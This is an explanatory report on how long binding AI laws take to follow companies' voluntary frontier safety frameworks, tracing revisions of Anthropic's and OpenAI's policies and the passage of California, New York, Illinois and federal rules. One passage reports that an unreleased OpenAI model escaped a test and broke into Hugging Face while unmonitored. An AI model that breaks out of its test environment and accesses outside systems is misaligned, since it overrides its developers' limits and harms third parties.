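# How long binding AI rules take to follow company safety policies, and whether safety measures weaken in the meantime

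## What is the gap between a company's safety policy and a binding rule?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* into effect on 19 September 2023. The company committed to test its models for dangerous abilities and to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind, though no law required it to. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, two years, three months and thirteen days later. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a policy of this kind and follow it, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

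The gap is the time between a developer's first published policy on a matter and the date on which a binding rule on that matter applies. A rule is binding if a public authority or a court can enforce it. Until such a rule applies, the public depends on companies' promises, which companies can change. Anthropic revised its policy three times before SB 53 took effect. People disagree about whether such revisions make the public less safe and whether competition between developers drives them.

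### What the companies promised

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Researchers often include risk in the definition. For example, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) uses "frontier AI" only for highly capable systems that could pose severe risks to public safety. The California Legislature needed a definition that a court could apply, so *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

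A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if one proves dangerous. Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer commits to delaying training or release until certain safeguards are in place.

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through an example of such a commitment. Its author helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so this is an insider's account. The capability threshold in the example is the ability to coach a malicious novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The novice has a college education but no relevant expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model crosses the threshold if its advice gives this person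 a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10 percent.

Evaluators then have to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold. They can't run the direct experiment, in which recruits try to build a real weapon with and without the model's help, so they use substitutes. They can set recruits laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but more often they give the model questions that are strictly easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, although better prompting or extra tools might have changed the result. Evaluators therefore try to get the model's best performance, and a cautious developer applies the safeguards some way before the model reaches the threshold.

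In the Carnegie example, the developer then needs two safeguards. It must reliably prevent determined users from getting the dangerous advice from the model. It must also make it very unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can remove the refusals. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should neither release nor store the model.

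Anthropic's 2023 policy has the same parts. The company sorted models into AI safety levels and placed Claude 2 at level 2. A model reaches level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completes half of the tasks in a test for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic committed to strengthening the security of its weights before training a level 3 model, and to having experts attack the safeguards before releasing one. Other developers' policies were less specific. OpenAI's early Preparedness Framework called for halting release at "high" risk and development at "critical" risk, but according to the Carnegie piece, Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework did not specify which safeguard each threshold required.

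*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2024) compared the only three frameworks available in August 2024. The number then rose quickly, largely because of a diplomatic deadline. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies had agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which committed them to publishing their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They promised to define thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all. By March 2025, METR (2025) listed twelve frameworks.

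At the end of 2025, METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still contained twelve frameworks, although four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework, while IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on devices. Not all twelve frameworks contain a complete if-then commitment. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting a release and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

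Companies had reasons besides the deadline to adopt safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, argued in *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that conventional risk management may not be adequate for the most severe risks. A framework also sets out what a company's security and testing teams must have ready, and by when. The Carnegie piece presented voluntary frameworks as prototypes for regulation, with a deliberate interval before binding rules. Companies would experiment for a year or two, formal standards and outside audits would follow, and policymakers could then turn whatever had proved practical into law, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now".

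### When a rule starts to bind

A government or a legislator proposes a rule, and a legislature adopts it, usually after amending it. Its duties become binding on the date of application. The enforcing authority's power to investigate and fine may start on the same day or later. The first enforcement action, a penalty or order against a developer, comes after that, if there is one.

The length of the gap depends heavily on which of these end points is used. AGORA's *California SB 53*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, dates the bill's proposal to 7 January 2025 and its enactment to 29 September 2025. From Anthropic's first policy, it took about fifteen and a half months to reach the proposal, a little over twenty-four to reach adoption and a little over twenty-seven to reach application. The gap to the first enforcement action can't be measured until one occurs. Someone could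 therefore make the law look quick by measuring to adoption, or slow by measuring to the first case a regulator wins.

The date of application is the best single choice because only from then on does a developer that ignores the rule break the law, whether or not anyone enforces it. But companies may change their conduct earlier, when the rule is adopted, because they prepare for laws they can see coming. They may also change very little once the rule applies if no authority can enforce it yet.

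The starting point is also debatable. Counting from the voluntary commitments that Anthropic and other companies made at the White House in July 2023 adds two months to the gap. For a developer that waited until the Paris deadline to publish its framework, the gap to the same Californian law is only about eleven months.

It is harder to determine whether the policy and the law cover the same thing. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework and comply with it, but they still choose their own thresholds and safeguards. The law therefore ended the interval for having a framework, but it sets no common threshold at which every developer must halt, so the interval for that kind of duty has not ended. The policy and the law also define catastrophe differently. Anthropic wrote in 2023 of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions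 of dollars in damage, while SB 53 refers to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

### Why the law comes later

Other technologies face the same delay. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the legal scholar Gary Marchant described how technology changes faster than the law that governs it, which lawyers now call the pacing problem. He argued that technologies are accelerating while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down, with legislation gridlocked and courts slow. This leaves some activities under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight.

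The European Union's AI Act came close to the first of those outcomes before it became law. Tekla Emborg recounts in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the European Commission's 2021 proposal covered AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT then reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook, and negotiators had to fit general-purpose models into a draft that wasn't written for them.

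Marchant compared the speed of law with the speed of technology. A company's safety framework, which is neither, can change nearly as fast as the technology because the people who write it work for the company that builds the models. They know what is coming next and don't need a parliamentary majority. The company can loosen the framework later just as easily.

Waiting can also be sensible. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can change its course easily but knows too little about its effects to choose well. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and firms depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma"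 for policymakers, in which acting too early may entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Both halves of the dilemma apply to frontier models. The Carnegie piece conceded in 2024 that many of the evaluations and safeguards then in favour could look ill-conceived after another year or two, which is a reason not to write them into statute. As for entrenchment, Bengio and colleagues put the number of people who use leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. Heavy use is only a rough sign of entrenchment, though, because a developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts almost at once but cannot recall weights it has released publicly.

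If-then commitments are partly meant to avoid the dilemma. They specify the response in advance but not when it will be needed, so people can accept the same text whether they expect dangerous abilities next year or never. The California Legislature took a related approach. It found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, and it made the practice a legal duty.

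### What "weakening" can mean

The gap would matter less if voluntary safeguards held until binding rules were in place. The common fear is that they weaken first, meaning that developers narrow, loosen or remove safety commitments or measures. People who voice this fear often fail to distinguish between changes in a framework's wording, in what a company does and in the eventual law, which each need separate evidence.

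Comparing successive versions of a safety policy shows how its wording has changed. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the published documents, identifies revisions that made commitments less specific or weaker. It also warns that outsiders cannot easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation without change logs and stated reasons. A shorter text is not necessarily weaker, and dropping a commitment that proved unworkable may not reduce anyone's protection.

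A company's practice is harder to observe than its written policy. The tests behind a framework can become more rushed while its wording stays the same, and this would show only in test reports, incidents, outside audits or accounts from insiders. A small case from Anthropic shows how text and practice can differ. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed, on its page of policy updates, that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval had run out. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The lapse was trivial and the company reported it itself, but a comparison of policy versions would count the longer interval as a loosening because it doubled the permitted time between tests. Comparing the versions would not show whether the tests got better or worse as a result.

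The law that eventually passes can also be weaker than earlier versions. Goodwin describes SB 53 as a milder successor to a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030. The enacted text instead requires developers to describe how they use third parties. A statute that is weaker than its first draft can still be stronger than the voluntary promises before it, because companies cannot drop legal requirements at will.

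The erosion hypothesis is that competition causes developers to weaken their safety commitments or practice between the date a developer first publishes a safety policy and the date a binding rule on the same matter applies. A further version is that competition also weakens the rule itself, through lobbying or legislators' fear of falling behind rivals.

People who promoted the frameworks half expected the hypothesis to come true. The Carnegie piece warned against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from "racing toward large commercial opportunities". It suggested a clause that would let a developer set its commitments aside if a rival that did not share them came close to building more capable models. In 2023, a footnote in Anthropic's first policy ruled out relaxing a safeguard merely because other companies' language models already posed the same risk, in order to avoid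 a "race to the bottom". There was also an opposite prediction, that a "race to the top" on safeguards would begin if developers could build powerful models only with strong safeguards.

The claim that competition erodes safety measures before binding rules apply is true only if loosened commitments outweigh tightened ones in that period and competition explains the difference. Changes that follow a rival's release, developers who cite rivals as their reason, or deeper cuts at the companies under the most commercial pressure would support it. The claim would be weaker if developers mostly corrected thresholds that testing had shown to be misplaced, or if a change of government explained the timing better than a rival's product did. If companies keep loosening their frameworks at the same rate after a law applies, the length of the wait was not the main problem.

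## How often do developers release models and rewrite their safety policies?

The largest developers release a new leading model every few months. Most of them revise their safety frameworks less often, and five of the twelve developers with a framework have never issued a second version. Anthropic is the exception. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, so conclusions drawn from its record don't apply to the others.

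### How quickly new models arrive

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Opus 4.1 on 5 August, Opus 4.5 on 24 November and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The gaps between these releases were 75, 111 and 73 days. OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 on 16 April 2025, GPT-5 on 7 August, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. All three companies released a new flagship within twelve days in November 2025.

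Developers kept up this pace through most of 2026. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, but it is a reposted news commentary and so a weak source. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report that accompanies the model, is dated 9 November.

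Public release dates understate how often developers produce new models, because developers use them internally first. METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic's research and found three unreleased models that had finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A safety framework that applied only at public release would not cover any of these models.

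Developers' leads over one another are also short. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, with Chinese models six to twelve months behind. Amodei runs one of the competitors, so he has an interest in this estimate, which he used to argue that even a six-week delay is substantial.

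Both Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed their model releases by the end of November 2026. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also moved the start of its next large training run from November to January. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and acknowledges that new safety requirements slow its releases. The pace of 2025 may therefore not continue into 2027.

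### The calendar of framework versions

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and any explanations they published for their changes. Seven developers had at least two labelled versions, and together they had made nineteen revisions, eight of them Anthropic's. The counts below come from that collection, which includes Anthropic's July 2026 revision.

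| Developer | Labelled versions | First published | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 19 September 2023 | Eight, the latest on 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 18 December 2023 | 15 April 2025; rewrite announced 18 August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 17 May 2024 | 4 February 2025; 22 September 2025; update dated 17 April 2026 |
| xAI | 5 | February 2025, as a draft | Four |
| Meta | 2 | February 2025 | One |
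| Microsoft | 2 | February 2025 | One |

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version of Google DeepMind's framework in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. The company later marked the announcement as updated on 17 April 2026, which probably corresponds to the fourth version in Zhu's count.

OpenAI has been slow to rewrite its safety policy. OpenAI (2023) called its first Preparedness Framework a "living document", but 484 days passed before OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced it. California's SB 53 went from proposal to application in less time, 359 days. OpenAI published the second version of its framework the day before it released o3, and that version was still in place when GPT-6 Astra came out.

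On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the text still dated from December 2023. OpenAI appears not to have published a third version by the start of December, when the second was nearly twenty months old.

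### Why a count of versions misleads

Anthropic has published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the revisions vary widely in size. The dates and changes come from the policy's changelog. Anthropic appears not to have released a version after 3.4 by the start of December 2026.

| Version | Effective date | Days since previous | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First policy |
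| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | New capability thresholds; less detailed rules for tests and safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | AI research threshold clarified |
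| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Company's trust gains powers over outside review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Chemical and biological weapons threshold revised |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | AI research threshold revised again; fewer staff guaranteed unredacted risk reports |

The median gap between revisions is about 44 days and the mean is 128, but neither is a good guide to how long a commitment lasts. The median mostly reflects the cluster of small amendments after version 3.0. Of the two large revisions, version 2.0 came after 392 days (about 13 months) and version 3.0 came another 497 days later (about 16 months). Five of the eight revisions came after SB 53 took effect, so the long wait for that law cannot explain them.

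Anthropic describes versions 2.1, 2.2 and 3.1 as minor. The changes were short, but at least two of them affected the company's commitments. Version 2.2 amended a single footnote, which determined whether the company had to protect its model weights against sophisticated insiders. Version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time the company developed models at the current one. Anthropic's reason was that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels, and it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

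Zhu traced every commitment from 3.0 to 3.1. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. Five of the 61 commitments had changed materially, a small share but more than the two clarifications Anthropic presented on its website.

Counting versions of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* also misses changes to related documents. Version 3.0 introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of the company's own safety goals, which Anthropic updates separately. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records, for example, that on 6 October 2026 the company met a goal for automated attacks on its own safeguards, and that it removed the goal from the list on 19 October. In the roadmap issued that day, Anthropic also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes'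 *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). None of this changed the policy's version number.

The new laws have led to still more documents. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company's own approach remains in its separate Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently. Anyone who wants to know what OpenAI has promised now has to read both, and the company can revise them at different times.

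### Who approves a revision, and who hears about it

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints some of the directors. The board does not need the trust's approval. Anthropic commits to recording the differences in a changelog and to publishing the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

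A legislature, by contrast, has to publish a bill before voting on it, which gives opponents time to object. Anthropic's procedure requires a decision from people above its day-to-day managers, but everyone with a vote is part of the company's own governance. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the policy rests on trust, since the company can change its contents at any time. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 post by Holden Karnofsky about the same rewrite, says in effect that this was always true, since Anthropic could also revise earlier versions and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first policy even committed the company to updating it regularly, and the versions up to 2.2 kept that commitment.

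OpenAI says that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review whether the protections around a model are sufficient, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Decisions about individual models can change what the company does without any change to its framework. For example, OpenAI had been requiring closer monitoring of Astra for eleven days when it announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework.

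The law does little to lengthen the notice. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. Developers that have signed the European code of practice must send each update to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. Zhu points out that neither regime requires developers to list each changed commitment, so a company can comply with a general explanation and leave readers to compare the texts.

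That comparison is harder for some developers' policies than for others. Anthropic has published redlines, which are marked-up copies showing every change, for five of its eight revisions, but it lists none for version 3.0, the largest. Other developers have published itemised changelogs or prose announcements. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

Zhu tested how much these explanations reveal by tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For 64 percent of the material changes, a reader of the developer's own account could not have learned both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30 percent, the account did not mention the change even in general terms. The exact percentages deserve some caution because a Claude model helped with the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently. The result for redlines depends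 little on judgement, since a redline shows every change by design.

### When the text changes under the same label

A developer can also change its safety framework without calling it a new version. Zhu found nine cases in which the text changed but the web address or version label stayed the same.

Some replacements may only correct typing errors, but nobody can check this without a copy of the old file. A regulator or employee who wants to show that a developer broke its framework needs the text that was in force on the day of the breach, and a version number is not enough to identify it. Zhu therefore stored each file with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, and recovered some of the older copies from the Internet Archive.

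The changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its main policy, lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the site that hosts them, so readers can see its description of the changes but cannot verify it.

### Why frequent revision can be a good thing

A safety framework that never changed would soon require developers to run the wrong tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy specified its tests in advance, with board approval. Within a year the company had replaced its test of autonomous abilities with one it considered stronger, although an ambiguous passage could have been read as requiring it to change the policy first. The policy also required tests to show that a model was short of a threshold by a safety margin of a factor of six in scale. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its methods could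 not predict such a margin with confidence, so keeping the number in the policy would have committed the company to a requirement it could not reliably meet.

Thresholds can also be wrong. Anthropic's first policy treated early signs of self-replication as grounds for stronger safeguards. In version 2.0, Anthropic decided that the abilities it had described did not justify stronger safeguards, and made the threshold a checkpoint that prompts further testing. The same revision added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research, a danger the first version had not singled out.

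OpenAI's experience shows the risk of revising safety policies too slowly. In July 2026 one of its unreleased models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Constantin quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. An up-to-date framework might not have prevented the breach, but OpenAI concluded afterwards that its old one no longer suited its models.

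The hardest threshold to define has been the one for AI research. Version 3.0 set it at the point where AI compresses two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI systems were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1. In version 3.4, it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles kept the overall rate of progress constant, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement.

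Once Anthropic crosses the threshold, it must get an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report it publishes on such a model. On 10 November 2026, four months after version 3.4, the company stated in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expected to build. Zinner notes that in a system card published the day before, the company had judged Mythos 5.2 itself to be below the threshold, with some uncertainty.

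METR's measurements are consistent with a borderline result. Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), although METR compared this with Anthropic's own earlier progress, not the 2018 to 2024 average in the policy. If employees' estimates are even roughly right, Anthropic would have crossed a threshold based on researchers' productivity months before it announced that it had met the one in its policy. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive, and The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months before.

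## How long have American laws taken?

California's SB 53 became binding 835 days after Anthropic's first safety policy took effect. New York's equivalent will become binding after 1,200 days, and Illinois's requirement for outside audits after more than 1,500. Congress has passed no comparable law, and for much of this time its members have argued over whether to stop the states from passing their own.

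The table counts days from 19 September 2023, the date of Anthropic's first policy. The last column shows how many times Anthropic had revised that policy by each date.

| Step | Date | Days | Anthropic's revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signs California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 741 | 3 |
| Governor signs New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | about 820 | 3 |
| SB 53 applies | 1 January 2026 | 835 | 3 |
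| Governor signs Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1,021 | 7 |
| RAISE Act applies | 1 January 2027 | 1,200 | 8 so far |
| Illinois audits begin | 2028 | at least 1,565 | 8 so far |

AI models improved a good deal over the same period. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it put the top score at 125.8 for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at 142.3 for o1 in December 2024. GPT-5 raised the top score to 150 in August 2025. At least two models therefore set records before SB 53 applied, and probably more did, because several companies released flagship models in between. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, four months before New York's law was due to apply.

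### California needed two bills

Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) on 7 February 2024, less than five months after Anthropic published its policy. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

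Wiener accepted several changes in August 2024, including some that Anthropic had asked for. He dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, while OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle these risks. The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

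In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill targeted only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He also worried that it would harm innovation. Supporters thought the size test was sensible because they expected dangerous abilities to appear first in the largest models, and because it spared small companies.

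Newsom's veto of SB 1047 delayed a binding rule by a year. California statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January, so most of SB 1047 would have applied from 1 January 2025, 470 days after Anthropic's first policy. Newsom signed SB 53, the bill's successor, exactly a year after the veto.

Meanwhile, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended more transparency from developers in June 2025. Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January without a duty to publish a safety framework, and he added one in July. This became the law's central duty and took effect about six months after he added it.

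For the first 141 of the 835 days, there was no bill. SB 1047 then took 235 days from introduction to veto, and another 100 days passed before Wiener introduced SB 53. That bill took 265 days to become law and 94 more to take effect. In all, lawmakers or the governor had a bill before them for 500 of the 835 days.

California also ended up with a weaker law. SB 53 has no ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audit. In exchange, Wiener got a bill that Anthropic endorsed and the governor would sign. Whether the public lost much depends on how well the stricter duties would have worked. A court applying SB 1047 in 2025 would have had to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk when experts disagreed about how to measure it.

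### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. The version it passed, like SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble SB 53. They removed the release ban and cut the maximum fine for a repeat violation from $30 million to $3 million.

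New York kept some stricter terms. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the state will set up an oversight office inside its financial regulator. Supporters of the rewrite argued that companies operating in both states could follow one set of rules. Critics thought New York had given up the part of its bill that limited what developers could release.

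New York's law applies about a year after Hochul signed it, while California gave developers only 94 days. The longer wait mainly delays the provisions New York added, because the same large developers have had to publish frameworks under California's SB 53 since January 2026.

Illinois later passed a more demanding law, Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). The legislature approved it in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and the governor signed it on 6 July. The annual audits it requires start in 2028, about eighteen months after the signing.

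The 1,565-day figure for those audits counts from Anthropic's first policy, which treats the audits and that policy as the same subject. But Anthropic did not promise a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its procedures until version 2.0, in October 2024. Counted from that promise, the gap is at least 1,173 days, still more than three years.

SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026, SB 53 lost its audit requirement before it passed, and Illinois then set a date of 2028. State laws on frontier models have therefore not steadily weakened. Illinois restored a requirement that California had dropped, although with a start date two years later than SB 1047 proposed.

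### Colorado replaced its law before it applied

Colorado's AI Act shows what can happen to an AI law after it is adopted but before it takes effect. The Act covers AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it isn't a counterpart to the companies' frontier safety policies.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024. It required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it was due to apply from 1 February 2026. In August 2025 legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice, so none of the original act's duties took effect.

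The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Businesses had objected to the cost of the original duties, especially for small firms. Polis had shared some of these concerns from the start and had asked legislators to improve the act before it took effect.

The act also faced lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the U.S. Justice Department, but Colorado rewrote it before any court had ruled (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The lawsuits may have hastened the rewrite, but they can't fully explain it, because the governor's doubts and the first postponement came earlier.

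The long phase-in probably mattered as much. Colorado originally allowed more than twenty months between signing its law and applying it, which gave companies time to prepare and opponents time to challenge it again. California allowed only 94 days, leaving almost no time for a second challenge. The Illinois audit requirement is more open to one, because legislators will meet in 2027, before the first audit is due.

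### Federal attempts to stop state laws

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Its supporters in Congress first tried to pass it without offering a federal safety law in exchange. Senator Ted Cruz proposed using a large budget bill to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium. A second attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

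President Donald Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband grant programme. EPIC's director argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) that an executive order alone cannot stop states from regulating. A state law stays in force unless a court blocks it, a federal statute displaces it or the state repeals it.

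The administration wanted a single set of rules that would help American companies compete. Its March 2026 legislative framework asked Congress to override state laws that imposed "undue burdens" or worked against a national strategy of "global AI dominance" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). The framework would have let states keep their general laws protecting children and consumers.

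Technology companies make a more practical case for preemption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. The bill count is better evidence of a compliance problem, although most AI bills do not concern frontier models.

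Opponents reply that states have acted because Congress has not. Butler saw no evidence that AI companies could not comply with existing state laws. He also argued that the companies had plenty of influence over new laws, since they had put hundreds of millions of dollars into political funds in 2025.

Federal pressure can affect state bills even when it has no legal force. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, won a state Senate seat that year and plans to reintroduce the bill.

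The pressure failed in other states. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite CCIA's request for a veto, and Illinois passed SB 315 after the executive order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump warned them not to.

The administration's safety measures for frontier models have been voluntary. In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which cannot be enforced in court. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

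### From a three-year block to a federal floor

In 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a different approach, in which Congress would replace some state laws with binding federal duties. They have published three versions, and each treats the states differently.

The first was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on 4 June. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but let states regulate how people use AI. Many of its safety provisions came from existing state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In a document quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office wrote that Congress would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws.

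Scott Peters, a Democrat who co-sponsored the draft, called it an encouraging first step towards legislation that could keep pace with AI. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. He worried that states could no longer respond to a new danger if Congress stalled again.

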